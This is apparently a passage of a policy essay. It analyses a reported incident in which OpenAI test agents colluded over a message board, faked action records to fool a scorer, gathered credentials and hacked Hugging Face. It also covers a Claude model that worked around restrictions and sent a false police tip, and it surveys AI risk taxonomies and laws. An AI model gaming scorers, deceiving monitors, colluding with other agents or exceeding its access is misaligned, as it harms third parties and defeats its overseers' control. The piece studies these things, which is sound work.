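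The figures for agents and messages are more reliable than those for motives. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and far too much text to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze it. They found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected that this method would fail catastrophically if models were scheming together. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on the questions, most of which resembled ones METR had published earlier, but OpenAI chose the dates and could redact non-public information.

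### The break-in as rogue AI

All four mechanisms that Hendrycks and colleagues describe appear in the incident, mostly in mild form. Proxy gaming is the clearest. OpenAI uses the boat-racing agent of 2016 as an illustration in its own account. It also found that attempts to probe the testing environment became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had reinforced these attempts.

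Some agents' goals drifted, and they set aside their own tasks to gather access and credentials for the group, which is also a modest kind of power-seeking. Others developed a way to make their records show one command while they ran another. At least 96 transcripts contain such fakes, all small and obvious experiments. The agents meant to deceive the scorer and rarely tried to mislead people, for instance by attaching an innocent description to malicious code.

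Several agents agreed to end their own runs, or to ruin their chance of passing, so that others could learn about the scorer. Some were reluctant, and other agents pressured them. This behavior doesn't fit the usual argument that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to preserve itself. A developer watching only for signs of self-preservation would have missed it, though it served the group's shared aim very well.

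The incident fits the definition of a rogue AI only in part. The agents pursued ends that nobody had approved and harmed another company, but passing a test is not in itself a goal against human interests. People also stopped them. The incident is weak evidence about whether people could stop a more determined group of agents, because for over a week nobody at OpenAI understood that an attack was under way.

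Cotra, one of the investigators, took a more alarmed view in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, calling the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last one. This judgment is about where such behavior could lead as models improve and doesn't depend on how much damage these agents did.

### The break-in by capability

In the scheme by Shevlane and colleagues, the break-in is mainly a case of cyber-offense, with some long-horizon planning and situational awareness. They wanted alignment evaluations to look for collusion with other AI systems, among other behaviors, though they pictured someone inducing a model to collude. In the break-in, one agent's request for help was enough to start the collusion.

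They had also warned that tests for dangerous capabilities could themselves cause harm. ExploitGym was such a test, and OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to see everything they could do. OpenAI later found that the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. A test under those conditions would have been much safer, but it would have revealed less about what a thief could do with the model without those protections. Evaluators therefore cannot leave every safeguard on and need to contain the test better.

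Testing agents one at a time would also have understated the danger. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even in a very long run. For example, an agent shuts down when it submits its answer, so it never sees the scorer operate. On the message board, an agent could leave a script that reported on the scorer to the others after it shut down.

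This shows an evaluator that the models can break into a real company. The capability list doesn't explain why they did it when nobody asked them to, or why they chose Hugging Face.

### The break-in by accountability

An analyst using TASRA has to imagine a larger version of the incident, since a breach at one company isn't harm on the scale of a society. OpenAI is clearly the accountable group, but what it expected is harder to establish. The research model was for internal use only, which suggests "bigger than expected", the type that includes lab leaks. If OpenAI expected its models to have a major impact but believed it had contained the test safely, the case is "worse than expected". If it knew of a substantial risk and went ahead, the case is willful indifference.

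OpenAI had several warnings. An agent left the first known note for other agents during training on 12 May. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to the shared software store, and on 4 July their activity crashed it. The security team closed one route the agents had used and rebuilt the store, which happened to erase the messages. OpenAI then restarted the tests, and within a day or so the agents had a new message board.

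OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. The team that saw the activity in May had a reason to worry, but the people who approved the restart may not have heard about it. The answer therefore depends on whose knowledge counts, as it did with Uber's engineers and chief executive.

### California's lawsuit

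State governments took up this question quickly. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August, citing a "complete lack of oversight". Iowa was also in the coalition of states that had written to OpenAI, and its attorney general, Brenna Bird, said the company had badly managed a security test.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he also accuses the company of making deceptive promises about safety and of being a public nuisance. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices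 and give up any profits from them.

Proving only that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack would leave the case under "worse than expected", as with the claims about ChatGPT's flattery. Bonta's stronger claim is that the company acted knowingly and deliberately left out protections while experimenting, which points toward willful indifference. But he also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped, and missing them would fit "worse than expected" instead.

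Bonta says the attack was one of 80 known incidents, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). That number would be most damaging to OpenAI if many of the incidents happened before July and the people running the tests knew about them.

Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to reports OpenAI had published and safeguards it had strengthened. OpenAI may have a fair complaint about being the only defendant, but that does little to show that the attack was unforeseeable. If the whole industry recognized the problem before the attack, a careful company would have planned for it.

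The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Bonta was still publicly explaining the suit on 22 November. The case is at an early stage, and what OpenAI should have foreseen remains in dispute.

### A false tip to the police

Much smaller incidents can involve similar behavior. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. In most cases, a model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a police site in Philadelphia, where it was marked as spam. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal tests.

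Filling in a web form takes hardly any skill, so an evaluator looking for dangerous capabilities would have nothing to record. TASRA's first question would not arise, because one false tip does not harm a society. Even the definition of rogue AI fits poorly, because nobody reported difficulty stopping the model.

The mechanisms behind the rogue-AI category are more useful here. Someone who had them in mind would notice that models from two companies had looked for ways around obstacles, and would ask whether training had encouraged this. The resemblance is a reason to investigate a small incident that would otherwise seem like just an embarrassing mistake. It could still be superficial, because a false tip and a coordinated hack may have quite different causes.

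### What the agents' aims explain

On 7 July, as the tests resumed, an investigator could have inferred from capability scores that the agents could probably break into many companies, and from the record of missed warnings that OpenAI might be slow to notice. Neither would have given the investigator a reason to expect Hugging Face to be a target.

An investigator who also knew that the agents would go to great lengths to satisfy a scorer could have guessed better. The agents were likely to go wherever they might learn about the scoring, and Hugging Face hosted records of another model's attempts at a closely related test. One agent had identified those records as promising on 9 July, the day before the group had any login credentials.

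The same aim explains why the agents kept attacking after they had the flags. It also explains why they tried to fake the record of their actions but not of their reasoning, since they seem to have assumed that the scorer would read only the actions. One leading coordinator apparently lost interest in Hugging Face when its helpers found nothing connecting the company's computers to the test. A thief after valuable data would have had no reason to leave then.

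OpenAI's figures support this explanation. Before the incident, its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one (0.93 ÷ 198 compared with 0.07 ÷ 700). Part of the gap may exist because an agent stops once it solves its task, which leaves it less time to find a message board.

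This aim is more useful than one that merely fits the event in hindsight, because it also leads to predictions that could turn out wrong. Trouble should be most likely where tasks are impossible and agents have a lot of time and can reach one another. Teaching models to report a broken task should reduce attacks on every target, including those nobody has thought to protect, whereas fixing Hugging Face's flaws protects only Hugging Face. If models with this training still break out during tests they could pass honestly, the explanation is wrong or at least incomplete.

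### Does talk of rogue AI excuse the operator?

Many news reports in July used the word "rogue", including *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026). Bonta's complaint dismisses such talk as science fiction. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as saying, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines." Dubach similarly argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that some 17,600 recorded actions "do not make a rogue AI", and wants to separate what the models did from what the surrounding system permitted.

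This objection is strong. OpenAI could have prevented the attack with ordinary precautions and no theory about its agents' aims. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably too favorable, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitoring. OpenAI already had monitors in July, but it was not running them on these tests.

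The independent investigation is also an example of the distraction that worries Bonta. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. The agreed questions covered the agents' behavior but not OpenAI's safeguards or its handling of the incident. The investigation therefore explains in detail why 100 agents joined the attack, but not why OpenAI restarted the tests. OpenAI disclosed the missed warnings in its own account, but no independent party has published a check of that part.

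Bonta's case nevertheless relies on what the models tend to do. He alleges that OpenAI's models cheat on tasks and try to deceive their monitors, and that the company knew this. Without such tendencies, a poorly secured sandbox would have been careless but much less dangerous. Bonta also writes that the models do not behave predictably, which is hard to reconcile with calling the attack entirely foreseeable unless people could predict roughly what kind of thing the models would do. The models' tendencies do not excuse OpenAI. If the company knew about them, it had a greater duty to contain the models, just as an owner who knows that a dog bites has a greater duty to keep it on a leash.

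The agents' aims can also be traced to the operator. OpenAI attributes the cheating partly to training that rewarded it, and believes the unauthorized messages began when agents extended what they had learned from training in teamwork. The company chose that training, even if it did not want the results, so saying "the AI went rogue" excuses the company only if no one asks why it did.

METR wants companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and have the worst ones investigated, ideally by people independent of the company, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would ask what motives drove the behavior and how training and deployment produced those motives. For the Hugging Face attack, they would need to examine the May and June training runs and the decision to restart the tests, all of which fell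 outside the scope METR and Redwood had agreed with OpenAI.

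## How later risk databases and laws combined the schemes

Each of the 2023 schemes explains only part of an incident like the Hugging Face attack. Researchers have since tried to combine such schemes in one database, and lawmakers have borrowed from several at once.

The AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began in August 2024 with about 770 categories of risk from 43 documents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). By March 2026 it had grown to 1,725 risks from 74 documents. Many of the risks overlap because the researchers recorded them much as each document described them.

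### Why the repository has two taxonomies

The researchers found it hard to fit all these risks into one taxonomy. Some documents sort risks by how, when or why they arise, and *The AI risk repository* cites TASRA as an example. Others sort them by the kind of harm, such as discrimination or cyberattacks. The broad causal types were too vague to identify particular hazards, and many hazards did not fit into them. Diffusion of responsibility, for instance, could cover a market crash, a biased hiring system or a polluted river, while a cyberattack could have almost any cause.

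The repository has a taxonomy of causes and a taxonomy of harms. The researchers adapted Yampolskiy's grid for the causes. They first tried to keep his division between internal and external causes, but "cause" proved too broad to apply consistently, so they instead asked which actor or entity was blamed in the source document.

| Question | Answers, with share of risks |
|---|---|
| Entity: whose decision or action causes the risk? | AI 42%, human 38%, other 20% |
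| Intent: is the harm an expected result of pursuing a goal? | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, other 30% |
| Timing: when does the risk occur? | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62%, other 25% |

"Other" covers unclear descriptions and, for the first question, harm that arises from the interaction between people and AI. An AI system's action can count as intentional because the definition requires only a goal and an expected result. The percentages reflect what researchers have written about, not how likely or severe the risks are, which the repository does not record.

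The second taxonomy has seven domains:

1. Discrimination and toxicity
2. Privacy and security
3. Misinformation
4. Malicious actors and misuse
5. Human-computer interaction
6. Socioeconomic and environmental harm
7. AI system safety, failures and limitations

These domains contain 24 subdomains. The researchers began with a 2022 taxonomy of risks from language models. That taxonomy had no suitable category for unsafe AI systems, attacks on AI systems, or competition between developers, so they added subdomains for these.

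The repository's seventh domain separates "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" (7.1) from "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" (7.2). The first is close to the rogue-AI category. The definition of the second lists eight of the nine capabilities that Shevlane and colleagues named, omitting long-horizon planning. It also adds plain failure of the AI system to the two routes to harm they considered, misuse and misalignment.

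The boundary is less clear in practice because the definition of 7.1 includes systems that use dangerous capabilities, such as deception or situational awareness, to spread or gain power. Coders had to choose the most relevant subdomain for each risk, and they could reasonably have put an escaping model in either.

### What happened to the 2023 papers

| Paper | Subdomains that coders assigned | Entities | Intent |
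|---|---|---|---|
| TASRA | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; competitive dynamics; governance failure; lack of capability or robustness | Human, AI | Intentional, unintentional |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Disinformation and surveillance; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; centralized power; competitive dynamics; governance failure; AI pursuing its own goals | Human, AI | Intentional, unintentional, other |
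| Shevlane and colleagues | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; dangerous capabilities | AI | Intentional |

Three of the four categories in the list by Hendrycks and colleagues are still recognizable after the schemes were combined: malicious use, the AI race and rogue AI. The fourth, organizational risks, has no subdomain of its own and probably falls under governance failure.

The capability paper's rule for what counts as dangerous covers misuse as well as misalignment, but the database's coders recorded only AI as the cause. A user who searches the database for risks caused by people would miss the paper.

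TASRA's categories change the most in the repository. TASRA's examples of willful indifference, such as pollution and injustice, reappear in the repository's description of competitive dynamics. Lab leaks, from "bigger than expected", and addictive products, from "worse than expected", appear under lack of capability or robustness. Diffusion of responsibility probably belongs under governance failure, which the repository defines as inadequate regulation and oversight. That definition draws attention to the government and away from the many companies or users whose actions add up to the harm.

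The coders did not list "other" as the entity for any TASRA entry, although it would suit a harm that arises from many people and systems together. They also did not place TASRA under multi-agent risks, where its production web would fit well. An earlier version of the taxonomy lacks that subdomain, so they may have coded the paper before it was added.

A single reviewer coded each risk, discussing difficult cases with the team, and the researchers have not tested whether independent users would code the risks the same way. They also acknowledge that dividing causes between humans and AI is a simplification, since many risks come from the interaction between the two. The repository is therefore a good index to the literature, but readers need to consult TASRA itself for what it says about responsibility.

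Simon Mylius used an automated method to apply the same taxonomy to real events in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and failures. Of 988 incidents, 699 have AI as the entity, 281 have a human, and 8 have "other". The "other" category makes up less than 1% of the incidents, compared with 20% of the risks in the literature.

Harm with several causes may be less rare than it appears in these records, because the automated labels are provisional and reporters can describe a chatbot's racist post more easily than a slow change in thousands of hiring decisions. The records also contain few cases of rogue AI. Of the 261 incidents in the seventh domain, 253 are cases of poor capability or robustness, and only 8 fall in its other subdomains.

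### Seven dimensions and a pathway

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes each risk by several characteristics at once. Chin calls the earlier groupings of catastrophic risks, including TASRA's, "fairly subjective" and criticizes most accounts of AI catastrophe for lacking concrete steps.

The paper covers six risks, including two kinds of loss of control:

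| Dimension | What it distinguishes | Sudden loss of control | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Deliberate or accidental harm | Variable | Unintentional |
| Competency | AI succeeds at something unwanted, or fails at something wanted | Competent | Variable |
| Entity | Humans, AI or both | AI | Variable |
| Polarity | One agent, or several interacting | Single-agent | Multi-agent |
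| Linearity | A direct chain of causes, or feedback and cascades | Linear | Non-linear |
| Reach | Harm mainly to those involved, or to third parties | Internalized | Internalized |
| Order | A direct effect, or a consequence of an earlier effect | First-order | Variable |

Chin connects the answers to possible remedies. Companies can respond to deliberate misuse by checking who their customers are, while harm from several agents requires mapping how the agents interact. This approach is more flexible than assigning each risk to one category, because an analyst can combine remedies from different dimensions.

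Chin also traces a pathway from each hazard to the resulting harm. For gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI that is good at many tasks. Companies adopt it widely, and it replaces human workers. People can no longer earn enough for their basic needs and lose their autonomy. A developer can do little at the start of this pathway because customers want the same ability that causes the problem. Most of the response therefore comes later, when governments and others manage how society adopts AI and make sure people can still meet their needs.

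Chin uses the flash crash as a historical precedent because the market had taken years to become dependent on automated trading. The crash shows that slow adoption can lead to a sudden failure, though Chin acknowledges that nobody lost their autonomy in it.

The dimensions still require subjective judgment. Chin's main discussion treats gradual loss of control as variable in competency and order, but the summary at the end of the paper lists it as competent and first-order. Chin also classifies biological weapons as an internalized risk, though most victims of an engineered epidemic would have had nothing to do with the AI system or the attacker. However, an analyst who gets one dimension wrong can still use the other six.

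Of the additions, polarity helps most with the problem TASRA raised, because its multi-agent option covers harm that nobody can trace to one agent. Chin's proposed remedies would help people find and understand such harm, but they don't establish who should pay for it or stop it.

### The EU code and the international report

The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI combines the rogue-AI and capability schemes. Chin lists the code's four systemic risks as cyber offense, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Loss of control corresponds roughly to rogue AI, and the other three resemble dangerous capabilities.

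The code also directs companies to consider sources of risk in a model's capabilities, its propensities, and the conditions in which people use it. The propensities include power-seeking and collusion with other AI systems. Shevlane and colleagues had earlier recommended considering both what a model can do and what it tends to do.

The code handles accountability by giving duties to the company that provides a model, regardless of what the company expected or intended. This avoids TASRA's difficult questions about beliefs, at least until something goes wrong and a court has to decide who was at fault.

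According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, the code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI has signed it. The code may partly explain why OpenAI brought manipulation back in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The European Commission's guidelines, also non-binding, count "serious cybersecurity breaches" related to a model among the serious incidents that companies must report.

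Compensation for victims is a separate problem. The EU withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability, and in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. Responsibility is difficult to divide among the companies that develop, adapt and use the same system. Recent incidents have also raised the question of who is responsible for harm during testing, before a company has sold anything.

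The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence chaired by Bengio, groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It classes loss of control as a malfunction and uses "systemic" for wider effects on society, such as lost jobs and reduced human autonomy. The EU code classes loss of control as a systemic risk, so a company and a scientist could both worry about systemic risk and mean different things. *The AI risk repository* warns about the confusion that arises when people use the same name for different risks.

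Classifying loss of control as a malfunction has the same drawback as TASRA's "worse than expected" type, because it groups systems that resist people with systems that are merely unreliable. The report's systemic heading can include harm that nobody intended and no single system caused. As a scientific review, the report can describe such harm but does not assign anyone a duty to prevent it.

### California's threshold for catastrophe

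California passed its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, in 2025. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model (one of the most advanced general-purpose models) will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

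- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The first item is mainly about misuse, and the third is close to rogue AI. The second is about the model's conduct, so nobody has to show that the model had a goal of its own. This is practical for a law because a court can examine what a model did more easily than what it was trying to achieve.

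Because the definition requires a single incident, it excludes harm that builds up across many smaller ones. If a chatbot's bad advice contributed to 60 separate deaths over a year, the total would exceed the threshold, but no single incident would. A financial crash that caused more than $1 billion in losses could also fall outside the definition if every trading program did what its owner wanted.

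*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) points out that California's choices matter beyond the state. SB 53's language has already reappeared in a draft federal bill that Anthropic presented to members of Congress, according to a Politico investigation summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Under the draft, the government could block a model only because of a foreseeable and imminent risk of similar size from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or "the model evading its developer's controls". The word "imminent" makes the draft even narrower, because people might foresee a gradual loss of control for years without being able to say that it was about to happen.

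### The SAFE AI Act draft

A proposal in Congress would make developers more directly responsible for rogue behavior. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on 19 November 2026. A discussion draft followed in early December. The proposal is not law, and Beyer said in November that the sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text.

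*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) mentions safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties, but not liability to victims. However, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

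Hugging Face would clearly benefit from such a rule. If the rule applied without proof of fault, Hugging Face would not need to show what OpenAI's managers knew in May or whether they should have foreseen the attack, which are central questions in California's suit. The distinction between "worse than expected" and willful indifference could still affect a penalty, but Hugging Face could recover its losses either way.

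This would also address much of the worry that calling an AI rogue excuses its operator. A company that said its model had acted against instructions would help prove the victim's case. Companies would also have a financial reason to find out how their models tend to behave before the models harm other people.

The rule is harder to apply to other cases, such as when hackers tricked Claude into breaking into organizations in 2025. The hackers intended the attacks, but Anthropic did not. If "unintended" refers to the developer's wishes, Anthropic would be liable for a crime that somebody else planned. If it refers to the user's wishes, the rule would cover rogue behavior but not misuse. The meaning of "third party" matters too, because people harmed by their own conversations with a chatbot are users and might have to rely on ordinary product liability instead.

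In a model bill for US states, the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, proposes that victims of catastrophic harm should not have to prove negligence, a defect or the absence of human control, because the cost should fall on those whose activity creates the risk. Developers could object that they might have to pay for harm that no reasonable precaution would have prevented, a consequence the institute accepts for the worst cases. It is reasonable to make those who create the risk pay, but liability becomes a weaker deterrent as the harm grows. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so once the harm is large enough to bankrupt it, greater harm does not increase what it could lose in a lawsuit.

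Hashim and colleagues write that, besides relying on lawsuits, the SAFE AI Act draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or public use. Testing before internal use matters because the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The secretary's emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to begin.

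Two rival bills would also create a testing system and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is less prescriptive. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Trahan has separately proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

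### When no single party is responsible

TASRA's arrest-predicting algorithm would be hard to handle under any of these rules. It did what its users asked, so a victim would have trouble showing that the model did something unintended. No single incident would meet California's definition, and the harm is not one of the four systemic risks in the EU code.

The code does leave companies some room to look further. Chin notes that its criteria for selecting risks include whether a risk is compounding or cascading, which could describe the loop between rejections, thefts and arrests. But each company would assess its own model, and might not know how thousands of employers and police forces were using the predictions or be able to change that use.

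Shared liability could help when several companies contribute to one product. In a second model bill, the Future of Life Institute (2026) proposes joint and several liability for the parties in a frontier model's value chain. A victim could then recover the full amount from any one responsible party, which could try to collect a share from the others. The victim would not have to work out whether the developer or a company that adapted the model was more to blame. They would still need to connect the harm to a particular model, which would be very difficult in the production web.

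The SAFE AI Act draft deals more directly with how AI gains capabilities than with how businesses later use it. It would let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Such a ban might delay software that can run a company without people. But once that software was on sale, a government would need different powers to keep people in charge of the shipping firms, factories and farms that used it.
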